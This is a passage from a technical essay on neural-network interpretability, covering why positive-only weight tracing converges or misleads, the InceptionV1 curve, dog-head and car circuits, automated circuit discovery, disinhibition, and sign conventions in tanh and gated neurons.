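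They then tested trained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer CIFAR-10 network. At a late layer, they replaced the values that a method was sending back with two random vectors, propagated both towards the input, and measured the cosine similarity between them at each layer. They used 200 images, with five random vectors for each. Similarity reached at least 0.99 for every rule they tested except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which keeps contributions of both signs and, in ReLU networks, equals the gradient times the input. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 1 − 10⁻⁶ even in the six-layer network.

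The maps confirm this. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photograph of both animals. Randomising the last layer's weights changes the network's output, but it barely changed the maps of the converging methods, apart from sometimes reversing their sign. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because most pictures in the standard image datasets have one object, so a map that doesn't depend on the label still highlights the right object.

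A trace converges more slowly through convolutional layers than through fully connected ones. If a layer only combines neurons at the same position in the image, signals from different positions never mix, and the trace converges separately at each position. It may then still retain where in the image the signal came from after losing most of the information about which features were involved.

### The same problem downstream

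All of these experiments ran from the output to the input. Sixt and colleagues did not test downstream traces, but we can safely infer that these have the same problem. To reverse a trace, we transpose each matrix (swap its rows and columns) and multiply in the opposite order. Transposing a non-negative matrix keeps it non-negative and does not change its rank, so if the product of the W⁺ matrices is close to rank one in one direction, it is equally close in the other. Unlike a trace of weights, Excitation Backprop also includes activations and rescales its steps to sum to 1, but the theorem only requires that there are no negative numbers.

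A long enough trace through only positive weights will rank the neurons in late layers in nearly the same order wherever it starts. The starting neurons affect only the total strength. A neuron may be at the top of the final list because it has many strong positive inputs, in which case it would also be there from most other starting points.

An easy way to check whether the end of a trace depends on the candidate neurons is to run the same trace from a few random neurons in their layer and compare the final lists by cosine similarity. If the similarity is close to 1, the end of the trace contains very little information about the candidates, however plausible its labels look. The problem grows with each layer, so the first step or two of the trace may still be informative.

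### Possible remedies

Zhang and colleagues' subtraction helps, but only because it puts negative numbers into the last layer. Every layer below it still has a non-negative matrix, so Sixt and colleagues argue that a network with more fully connected layers would again produce the same map for every class. A second proposal uses the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers and a positive-leaning rule for the convolutional ones. Under these rules, randomising VGG-16's weights did change the maps, but the later layers could only make whole regions brighter or dimmer and could not change which details stood out within them.

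Keeping negative terms throughout works better than tracing only positive ones. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations on an input with those on a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and sends positive and negative contributions back separately. At each layer, the positive stream combines positive contributions sent through positive weights with negative contributions sent through negative weights. Two negative steps can therefore produce a positive contribution, which positive-only tracing never allows. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that each stream used only weights of its own sign, the method converged like the others. This is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence in DeepLIFT.

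Negative weights can keep traces from converging. If we make one of the four weights in the two-neuron network negative, so that the matrix becomes [[0.6, −0.4], [0.4, 0.6]], the two traces stay perpendicular through any number of layers. But if both of the 0.4s are negative, the traces after three layers are (0.504, −0.496) and (−0.496, 0.504). These are almost exact opposites, so the starting point determines little more than the sign. Sixt and colleagues also found that a common LRP setting that counts positive contributions double and negative ones once still converged.

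Most people who trace weights by hand instead keep only a few connections per neuron. The theorem may then no longer apply, because two neurons whose remaining connections don't overlap have perpendicular columns. In the original two-neuron network, keeping only each neuron's strongest connection leaves [[0.6, 0], [0, 0.6]], and the two traces never meet. The first neuron then leads only to its counterpart, with a strength of 0.6³ = 0.216 after three layers.

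The full sum for the same start was 0.504 to that counterpart and 0.496 to the other neuron. The cutoff dropped more than three quarters of the total, including everything that reached the other neuron. A short list can therefore make a pathway look specific even when the positive weights together spread the signal almost evenly.

Dropping weak signals doesn't always prevent convergence either. RectGrad sets the lowest 98% of backward signals to zero at each layer, yet it was among the methods that reached a similarity of 0.99. It isn't a direct test of top-k tracing, because it selects by signal size rather than by each neuron's weights, and the theorem doesn't cover it. But its result is a reason to run the comparison with random starting neurons even on a heavily pruned trace.

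### Why the maps still look sensible

The maps these rules produce often outline the right object, even if the rules lose information about the output they are supposed to explain. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that this happens because the maps largely reproduce the input.

In a layer of ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point in random directions, a neuron activates only if its weights point to the same side as the input. If we add up the weights of the active neurons with positive multipliers, the parts perpendicular to the input cancel and the sum points roughly towards the input. The ordinary gradient spoils this resemblance by giving some active neurons negative multipliers. A rule that discards negative terms preserves it.

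Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the map approaches the input if the layer has enough neurons and the weights are random, average zero and favour no direction. For deeper networks, they prove that a backward signal that matches a layer's activations produces a map closer to the input than a random signal does. This second proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to be perpendicular and equal in length. Random weights nearly meet this condition, but the weights of a trained VGG-16 meet it less closely. Consistent with this, the trained network's maps resembled the input less than a random network's did. They lost the background and kept mainly the edges of the object.

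This also explains why randomising the last layers changes the maps so little, since new random weights produce the same resemblance. Zheng and colleagues prefer their account to the rank-one explanation, partly because it also covers methods such as RectGrad. They also tested a case where they believe the two explanations predict different results. They deleted nearly all the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps then lost much of their content, although under the rank-one theory, as they read it, no change to the top layers should matter.

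The experiment supports the alignment account but is weak evidence against the theorem. Deleting almost every weight is likely to produce columns that are empty or perpendicular, and these are the cases that the theorem excludes. The two explanations are also compatible. The theorem explains why the starting point stops mattering, and the alignment account explains why the direction that remains looks like the picture. (Binder and colleagues offer a third reason for the insensitivity to randomised weights, which is that the z⁺ rule keeps its values between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. This limits the size of the values but does not by itself explain why maps for different classes look the same.)

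A recognisable outline in a positive-only map is poor evidence that the rule has followed the network's decision, because a network with random weights also produces one. Traces that use only weights have no input image to resemble, so their results have to be checked in some other way.

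## Pathways traced in an image classifier

The Circuits group traced the best-known pathways in InceptionV1, and for some of them it also gathered evidence that did not come from weights. Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. By 2020, according to his slides, the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. *Zoom In* presents circuits for curves, dog heads and cars, with the strongest evidence for curves and the weakest for cars.

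### Curve detectors

Mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues call such a set of neurons a family.

These neurons get their main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The pattern described earlier for one pair of detectors, with positive weights along the curve, appears between every early and later curve detector of similar orientation. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side where the curves line up better. Early detectors of the opposing orientation have negative weights all along the curve. The whole pattern of weights rotates with each neuron's preferred orientation, which is evidence that the pattern is not an accident of one neuron.

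Many of the connections pass through a bottleneck, a small set of neurons between the two detectors. For these, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it, and acknowledge that this ignores one ReLU. Most of the "weights" in their pictures are therefore sums of path products with every gate set to 1, rather than single numbers from the trained network.

Positive weights alone also explain most of the circuit's earlier layers. According to the group's summary, quoted in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters, which respond to small oriented stripes, combine to form rough line detectors. These form proper line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn form the curve detectors. At each stage, the earlier neurons have positive weights along the tangent of the shape they help to detect.

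Tracing only positive weights would omit the inhibition between opposing orientations. The early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not, probably because of the negative weights. Suppose an early detector has an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and the detector for the opposite curve has the reverse. If a later neuron receives the first detector's output with a weight of +1 and the second's with a weight of −1, the opposite curve gives it an input of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so it does not activate. Without the negative weight, the input is 0.3, and the later neuron still responds weakly to the opposite curve.

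Olah and colleagues also followed the curve detectors downstream. These feed neurons including detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which use them as one would expect. This is a useful check on the curve detectors' labels, because a mislabeled neuron would probably feed neurons that have little to do with curves. But the check depends on the labels of the downstream neurons, which can also be wrong. One neuron in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded, for no clear reason, at two other angles. The images that excite it showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

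### Evidence from images

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which do not use the circuit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) develop these four in *Curve Detectors*, and much of their work focuses on a single neuron, 3b:379. When they generated images to excite the curve detectors as strongly as possible, they always got curves, even when they pushed the procedure to produce varied images.

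The researchers then drew artificial curves with different orientations and amounts of bend. The best curve raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Sharp angles excited it less, and the response grew as they rounded off the corner. A neuron that only detected lines in the right direction would not behave this way. Colour and brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in a curve's orientation or bend could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the researchers describe the neurons as fragile.

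When photographs that strongly excite one detector were rotated, that neuron's response faded and its neighbour's rose, which is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The family of detectors leaves some gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill them. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found further curve detectors that are not single neurons, so a trace that only goes from neuron to neuron would miss them.

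Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Almost all the strongest activations came from curves. But 3b:379 activates in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to activate it weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When they weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%. The evidence that the neuron detects curves is therefore strong for high activations and less certain for low ones.

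One of these results also supports the interpretation of the negative weights. The images that pushed the neuron's input furthest below zero contained curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation, as we would expect if detectors of opposing curves inhibit the neuron.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Someone who understands how a circuit works should be able to build one, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding this way in *Curve Circuits*. As Rabiza (2024) describes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, they started with a blank network and set its weights by hand to reproduce the families of neurons and the connections they had inferred. They then showed the same artificial curves to this network and to InceptionV1, and compared the responses.

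According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Shah gives the size as around 50,000 parameters and says that one author chose the values without looking at the original network. Symmetry made this manageable because the neurons in a family are rotated copies of one another, so a person who understands one mostly understands the rest. Shah estimates that this cuts the work by a factor of about 50.

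The handmade neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did to curves across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the natural ones, they were not robust to colour and texture. The reimplementation therefore reproduces how InceptionV1 responds to the shape of a curve, but not everything that lets it find curves in photographs.

The second network is much stronger evidence than a plausible set of labels, because a vague idea of how curves are built from lines would not be enough to fill in its 50,000 numbers. It shows that the algorithm can detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that algorithm to detect them. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights into the curve detectors whose role they don't understand, and we can't learn what those weights do in InceptionV1 from a network built without them.

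### Dog heads

The dog-head circuit covers four layers and includes much more inhibition. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways that run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, then merge in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

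The positions of the weights also make sense. Some neurons in these pathways detect a head together with a neck and respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways merge, the regions of positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snout is at the same point for both.

Positive-only tracing would keep both pathways and the place where they merge. To see what it would lose, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same position. A simplified version of the circuit, with every weight set to +1 or −1, is

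L = ReLU(l − r)

R = ReLU(r − l)

head = L + R

Without the negative weights, L is just l, R is just r, and the last neuron adds them up:

| l | r | head | head without the negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two versions agree when the evidence points only one way. When it points both ways, the real circuit responds less and the traced one responds more. As a dog head detector, the traced version would respond most strongly to a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, while the simplified circuit with inhibition wouldn't respond to it at all. Olah and colleagues say that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some of the properties of XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They were surprised that training had produced it, since detecting a jumble would have been easier. Someone who traced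 only positive weights would probably conclude that the network had learned this easier method.

The weights are the evidence for the two pathways and the inhibition between them. Dataset images and generated images provide separate evidence for the neurons' labels. For example, Olah asks in his slides whether one of the dog-head neurons might detect only snouts or a special fur texture. The image generated for that neuron contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which makes both alternatives less likely.

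The slides also report that when the group removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This confirms that the neuron matters for the orientation in its label, which neither its weights nor the images that activate it most could establish. It does not test the inhibition between the pathways. Testing that would require removing the negative weights between them and checking whether the merged neurons start responding to jumbled heads. *Zoom In* also notes that parts of a head influence the later detectors by more direct routes that bypass both pathways, so the pathways are only part of how the network detects dog heads.

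### Cars

The car circuit starts with the mixed4c neuron mentioned earlier, which responds to windows above wheels. Its outgoing weights lead mainly to neurons that look like dog detectors, which makes an otherwise excellent candidate less suitable for tracing how InceptionV1 recognises cars.

Someone following the usual procedure would record a pathway from cars to dogs, then trace the network's dog recognition. The resulting map would be misleading about cars even if every weight and label in it were accurate.

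A small example shows how the car information can survive. Suppose that three neurons each respond to a different kind of dog with an activation of 2. A car raises all three to 1. The top images for each neuron are then all dogs. Now connect them to a later neuron with a weight of +1 each and a bias of −2:

| Image | Activations of the three dog neurons | Input to the later neuron | Its activation |
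|---|---|---|---|
| one kind of dog | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two kinds of dog in the same place | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The later neuron detects cars, although all of its inputs come from "dog neurons". It also responds wrongly when two kinds of dog appear in the same place, so the arrangement only works if that rarely happens. None of the three neurons can identify a car alone, since an activation of 1 could also come from a faint dog. The information about cars is in the pattern across all three, so a trace that keeps only the strongest receiver would lose it.

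One precaution is to check how each receiver responds to the concept at the start of the trace, as well as to its own top images. Here, showing the three neurons a few cars would reveal the overlap. A more thorough solution is to trace directions instead of neurons. *Zoom In* gives the weight between two directions as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where n₁ and n₂ list how much each neuron contributes to each direction. In the example, the direction (1, 1, 1) represents the car feature. That direction is hard to find without already knowing what to look for.

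Sparse autoencoders are one way to find such directions. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* notes that autoencoder features can replace neurons in the same formula, and also describes a way to connect features by ablation. The researchers remove the activation vector most closely related to a feature, find which vector in the next layer changes most, and match that vector to a feature by cosine similarity. One chain traced in the study ended in one feature that detects dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dog legs.

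The evidence for the car circuit in *Zoom In* consists of the weights and the labels of the neurons at both ends. The essay reports no intervention on the circuit, so we don't know from this case how much the car information spread among dog neurons contributes to the network's final answer.

### Automating the search

These circuits took a lot of work. *Curve Detectors* says that the group expected to need a week to understand the curve family and instead spent months on it. *Granular Concept Circuits*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, automates the forward trace. It starts from a query, usually one image, and grows a separate circuit for each neuron that responds unusually strongly to it:

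1. Run the query through the network and find the neurons whose activation ranks in the top 1% across all the sample images. These are the root neurons.
2. Set one root neuron to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. This gives the neuron sensitivity score.
3. Compare the images that most excite the root with those that most excite each neuron in the next layer. This gives the semantic flow score.
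4. Connect the root to every neuron that passes a threshold on both scores.
5. Repeat from the newly connected neurons until no new connections pass.
6. Do the same for every other root neuron.

The sensitivity score is an ablation effect with negative values set to zero. In the two-neuron sum used earlier, A scores 1.5, while B scores 0 because removing it raises the later neuron's activation. The method then divides the scores by their sum. It models the upper tail of the scores to set a threshold and selects the unusually high ones, so nobody has to choose a cutoff by hand.

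The semantic flow score is the share of the source's top images that are also among the target's top images:

semantic flow = |source images ∩ target images| / |source images|

If 6 of the source's 10 top images are also in the target's top 10, the score is 0.6. The researchers suggest using the average score over all neurons as the threshold. They added this requirement because a neuron can strongly affect another that seems to respond to something unrelated, and they regard such connections as spurious.

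The car circuit gives reason to doubt that they always are. The top images of a car neuron and a dog neuron hardly overlap, so this method would probably reject the connections that carry car information in InceptionV1. It would avoid the mislabelled pathway from cars to dogs, but only because the trace would end there. It also discards negative effects, so it would miss the inhibition between the neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

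The method uses activations to choose the roots and compute semantic flow, and an intervention to compute sensitivity, without using the weights directly. This has the advantage of accounting for thresholds, because a neuron far below its threshold will show no fall in activation. It also makes each circuit specific to a particular query, so the sensitivity scores could change with a different image even if the root neuron stayed the same.

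For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Given several images at once, it found a shared "wheel" circuit for tanks, minibuses and moving vans. To test whether such circuits matter, the researchers removed all the neurons in them and measured the logit, the raw score a network gives to a class before converting scores to probabilities. They averaged over 100 random ImageNet images and compared the result with removing equally many neurons at random or from outside the circuits:

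| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.35 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits. (The paper gives 1.74 for the last figure, which doesn't match its own columns.) The neurons in the circuits clearly matter for these images. But the method chooses its roots from among the neurons most excited by the image, and removing very active neurons is likely to do more damage than removing random ones. A fairer test would compare the circuits with equally active neurons chosen without tracing.

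Removing a circuit also can't show that it is sufficient. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested sufficiency on a different kind of circuit by keeping only its features and disrupting everything else with noise. The circuit alone did about as badly as a random one of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the features outside it brought the recovery score to only 0.50, but restoring 4% brought it to 0.98. Restoring outside features made little difference with a random circuit. So the circuit was important, but it depended on a few very active features that the search had left out.

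*Granular Concept Circuits* tested its connections separately, in the last block of ResNet50. Removing connections in order from highest to lowest sensitivity score made the network steadily worse, and adding them back in the same order improved it. An earlier method, which multiplies activations by gradients and finds one circuit instead of many, did slightly better on this test. The researchers argue that their method provides more detail because it separates the concepts.

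Thirty-three people also judged the circuits. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average ratings were 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for capturing what several images had in common. Over 90% found the connections appropriate. These ratings show that the circuits make sense to people, but they don't establish that the network uses those pathways.

Changing activations on a misclassified photograph gives more direct evidence of what individual circuits do. ResNet50 had labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing the neurons in a circuit related to soccer balls raised the logit for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations in a circuit related to schipperkes. Some strong connections remain hard to interpret, and strict thresholds can split one concept across several circuits.

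## Why the sign of a weight does not settle its function

The small network traced earlier is simple enough to check by running it. Its input a is either 0 or 1, and the other values are

b = ReLU(0.5a)

c = ReLU(1 − 2a)

d = ReLU(3a − 5)

y = 0.4b − 2c + 2d

Positive-only tracing ranked the path through d first and the path through b second, and it dropped the path through c. Running the network on both inputs gives a very different picture:

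| | Value when a = 0 | Value when a = 1 | Weight to y | Contribution to the change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −2 | +2.0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| y | −2 | 0.2 | | +2.2 in total |

Turning a on raises y by 2.2, and 91% of that increase comes through the path that the trace dropped. The path that the trace ranked first contributes nothing, because d activates only when a is above 5/3.

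### Disinhibition

When a is 0, the bias of 1 keeps c active, and c holds y down at −2. Turning a on switches c off, so y rises. This effect, in which a raises y by suppressing c, is called disinhibition.

Keeping the negative weights would bring c back into the map, but d would still wrongly rank first. The path products are 0.2 through b, 4 through c and 6 through d. They add up to 10.2, more than four times the real change. The product for c is too large because c reaches zero when a is 0.5, and increasing a further removes no more inhibition. However strong the weight from a to c, this path can't raise y by more than the 2 that c was subtracting.

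Disinhibition also needs an inhibitor that is already active. If c had a bias of −1 instead of 1, it would be zero whether a was on or off. The two weights of −2 would still multiply to 4, but a would have no effect through this path. In a larger network, an inhibitor's activity may depend on many other neurons, so a candidate neuron can disinhibit its target on one input and have no effect on another. Two negative weights in a row are a reason to look for disinhibition, but confirming it requires checking the neurons' activations.

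Attribution can miss it too. It is natural to measure a's contribution on the input where a is active. On that input a is 1 and c is already off, so a small change in a affects y only through b. The gradient is 0.2, and so is activation times gradient. When a is 0, the gradient is 4.2, but multiplying it by an activation of 0 gives 0. Neither calculation gives the effect of 2.0 that comparing the two runs shows.

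Positive-only tracing misses paths whose negative weights multiply to a positive product. For a rough estimate of how many, suppose that positive and negative weights are equally common and independent of one another. A quarter of all two-step paths then have two positive weights, and another quarter have two negative ones, so the trace finds half of the paths with a positive product. Over four steps, half of all paths have a positive product but only one in 16 has all positive weights, so the trace finds an eighth of the paths with a positive product. Trained weights aren't random, but the share of these paths that the trace misses will usually grow with its length.

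A strong positive weight can also lead to an inhibitor. If the network had a fourth middle neuron, e = ReLU(4a), with a weight of −1 to y, then e would be first on a's list of receivers, and turning a on would lower y by 4 through e. Someone who stopped the trace after one step would record e as a's main destination, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a supports whatever e is connected to.

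Disinhibition is easier to look for by working backwards from the target. Researchers can list the neurons with strong negative weights into the target, keep those that are active on ordinary inputs, and then check whether any of the candidate neurons inhibit them. This adds only one short search per target, whereas following every negative weight forwards would roughly double the number of connections at each step.

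### When the sign is a convention

In networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, the sign of a single weight has no fixed meaning. Tanh is a smooth function that ranges from −1 to 1, and it is symmetrical around zero, so that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Take a neuron with incoming weight w, bias β and outgoing weight v, and reverse all three signs. On an input x, the next neuron receives

(−v) × tanh(−wx − β) = v × tanh(wx + β)

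which is what it received before. If w was +2 and v was +3, they are now −2 and −3. Positive-only tracing keeps this path in the first network and drops it in the second, although the two networks give the same output on every input. Each tanh neuron can be reversed independently, so a network with ten of them has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions that differ only in their signs. Which one training arrives at depends on the random starting weights.

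The sign of the path product stays the same, though, because reversing a neuron in the middle of a path flips the signs of two weights on that path. In the example, the product is +6 in both versions. So in a tanh network it makes sense to call a whole path between two fixed ends positive, but not a single step within it.

(ReLU networks don't have this symmetry, because reversing the input of a ReLU neuron does not reverse its output.)

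The signs in a gated neuron are also partly a convention, as noted earlier. Such a neuron reads from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. If g, u and o are the neuron's gate, linear input and output weights, each a vector, then on an input x it adds

Swish(g·x) × (u·x) × o

to the stream. Reversing both u and o leaves this unchanged, so the sign of one means little without the sign of the other.

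*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* uses a quantity that doesn't depend on this choice, the cosine similarity between u and o. When the similarity is clearly positive and the gate is open (g·x is above zero), the neuron adds more of the direction it has read, which the paper calls enrichment. When the similarity is clearly negative, the neuron removes some of that direction, which the paper calls depletion. In all 12 models examined, the median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones.

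In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons wrote to a direction they also read (similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5). In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. More than 80% of these neurons belonged to one class, conditional enrichment, in which the gate reads a different direction from the one the neuron strengthens. The study suggests that these neurons add related concepts to what the model already represents, for example turning "Ireland" into "Dublin", but it leaves the ablation experiments that could test this to later work.

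### One output weight, two effects

Even with a fixed sign convention, a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the sign of a weight alone doesn't determine its effect. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative, which happens if the context involves time but the model isn't yet predicting "when". If the context doesn't involve time, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when". A trace that assumed positive activations would list the neuron only as a suppressor.

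For many of the neurons the study describes in detail, though, activations of one sign were much larger than those of the other, and often easier to interpret. Someone tracing such a neuron could find the dominant sign from a sample of inputs and, if it is negative, reverse the signs of the output weights. This may not work as well for other neurons, because the study chose these for looking interpretable and all of them come from the last layers.

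Another neuron in the same model depends on Swish's small dip below zero. Its weights make it a depletion neuron for "again". But on the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative. That reverses the neuron's effect, so it strengthens "again".

For a single neuron, the reversal is usually weak because Swish never falls below −0.278 and GELU never falls below −0.170. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and most of their gates are closed at any given token (a word or piece of a word). In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token in ten gated language models.

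Suppose a direction is present with a strength of 1, and four neurons each read it with a weight of +1 and write it back with a weight of +1. One neuron's gate is open, with an input of 1 and a Swish output of 0.73. The other three gates are closed, each with an input of −1.28 and a Swish output of −0.28. The open neuron adds 0.73 of the direction, while the closed ones together subtract 0.84. The net effect is negative even though all the linear input and output weights are positive.

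In the ten models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the combined output of a layer's gated neurons reduced the average direction in their input by 15% to 46%. Individual directions varied widely, and between a fifth and a third of them grew instead. In the middle layers, between 53% and 91% of neurons had output weights that pointed at least slightly along their linear input weights, so from the weights alone we would expect these neurons to strengthen what they read.

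They also tested the effect of the dip by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. At the start, each layer's addition to the residual stream tended to point slightly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of −0.184. By the end, the average was +0.021, whereas the same extra training with the usual activation function left it at −0.170. This is strong evidence that the dip causes the opposition between layers in this model, and a single run with Llama-3.2-1B gave the same result. The change also raised the model's prediction loss by 0.165 nats.

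An earlier study had interpreted this opposition as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan consider it weak evidence for that interpretation, because a layer's neurons damped the previous layer's contribution no more than they damped that layer's contribution at an unrelated token. Likewise, if the neurons at the end of a traced pathway write against a feature, they may write against nearly everything they read.

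### Influences that cancel

Adding up signed path products can hide a strong influence completely. *Visualizing Weights* describes a boundary detector in InceptionV1, mixed3b 345, that gets input from neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and its absence on the other. Some of these neurons prefer the detail on the left and others on the right, so the boundary detector responds to both arrangements.

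*Visualizing Weights* multiplies out the weights to the boundary detector from neurons two layers back, as the Circuits group did for the bottlenecks in the curve circuit. One of these earlier neurons, conv2d2 89, strongly affects the detectors in the layer between. But its multiplied-out weights are close to zero because it excites the boundary detector along some paths and inhibits it along others, and these effects nearly cancel.

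A simplified version shows how. Let p be the amount of fine detail on the left and q the amount on the right:

m = ReLU(p − q)

n = ReLU(q − p)

boundary = m + n

This has the same form as the simplified dog-head circuit. The path from p through m has a product of +1 and the path through n has a product of −1, which add up to 0. But p affects the boundary detector whenever p and q differ, even though a sum of 0 would imply that it has no effect. If p is 2 and q is 1, the detector's value is 1, and raising p raises it. If p is 1 and q is 2, the value is also 1, but raising p lowers it.

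Positive-only tracing goes wrong here as it did with the dog heads. The traced circuit computes p + q, which is largest when there is fine detail on both sides. The real detector finds no boundary in that case. One would conclude from the full sum that fine detail doesn't matter to this neuron, and from the positive half that the neuron detects it.

Voss and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem. One is to compute the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two neurons. In the simplified detector, this is +1 and the smallest is −1, so seeing both would reveal the conflict. Another is to take the gradient on a particular image. A third is to collect gradients over many images and break them down into a few typical cases. All three take into account the gates, which multiplying out the weights ignores, but the last two again require a sample of inputs.

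Breaking down the weights themselves is less reliable here because its basic version puts the detectors for both arrangements into a single component, which hides the same distinction.

Multiplying out weights works well when the gates matter less. Another neuron in the same layer, mixed3b 208, responds to black-and-white centres and gets its strongest inputs from several neurons that compare black and white with colour. Multiplying through them shows that they all detect an absence of colour in the centre. So a sum near zero isn't always misleading, but it does not establish that two neurons are unrelated. A simple check is to add up the positive and negative path products separately. If both totals are large, their sum is little evidence of how the neurons are related.

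### What signs can guarantee

Some conclusions about direction do hold on every input. Each gate in a ReLU network is either 0 or 1, so a path passes on either the full product of its weights or nothing. Through that path, raising the first neuron can move the last one only in the direction of the product's sign, if at all. If all the paths between two neurons have positive products, raising the first never lowers the second.

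The small network meets this condition, since its three path products are 0.2, 4 and 6, so we can be certain without running it that turning a on won't lower y. But this guarantee depends on knowing that the path through c has two negative weights. Positive-only tracing drops that path after its first step, so the trace can't rule out that the rest of the network lowers y by more than b and d raise it.

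This condition becomes hard to meet over several layers, because a few negative weights are enough to produce paths of both signs. A direct connection between two ReLU neurons is a single path, so its sign gives the direction of the effect as long as the receiver is above its threshold. Much of the Circuits group's interpretation of the curve detectors relies on direct connections like these, where the signs are informative.

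Swish and GELU weaken the guarantee because they slope downward for some inputs. Gated neurons remove it because they multiply two numbers, and the sign of one can reverse the effect of the other.

### Neurons with only one sign

In the networks discussed so far, one neuron can excite some neurons and inhibit others, which most biological neurons can't do. *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* (Park, Zhang and Choe, 2025) describes Dale's law as the principle that a neuron releases only one type of neurotransmitter and is therefore either excitatory or inhibitory. The paper lists several artificial networks that follow this law strictly, for example by forbidding negative weights or by giving excitatory and inhibitory neurons separate weight matrices.

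Park and colleagues use a softer version. Their image classifier has two sets of weights between the neurons of one layer, and a penalty during training pushes the average of one set up and the average of the other down. A set with a positive average can still contain negative weights, so "excitatory" here describes the set as a whole. With two of the four penalties they tried, which set becomes excitatory isn't fixed in advance. Anyone tracing such a network would still have to check the individual weights.

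Requiring all of a neuron's outgoing weights to have the same sign removes the ambiguity in a single step, provided activations can't be negative. An excitatory neuron then raises the input of every neuron it connects to, and reversing its signs would break the constraint. But positive-only tracing can then find only chains of excitatory neurons, because inhibitory neurons have no positive outgoing weights and the trace stops when it reaches one.

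A network may contain almost no such chains. In *Random noise promotes slow heterogeneous synaptic dynamics important for robust working memory*, Rungratsameetaweemana, Kim and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another over time. Each network had 200 units, of which 160 could only excite other units and 40 could only inhibit them. A sigmoid function kept every unit's firing rate between 0 and 1.

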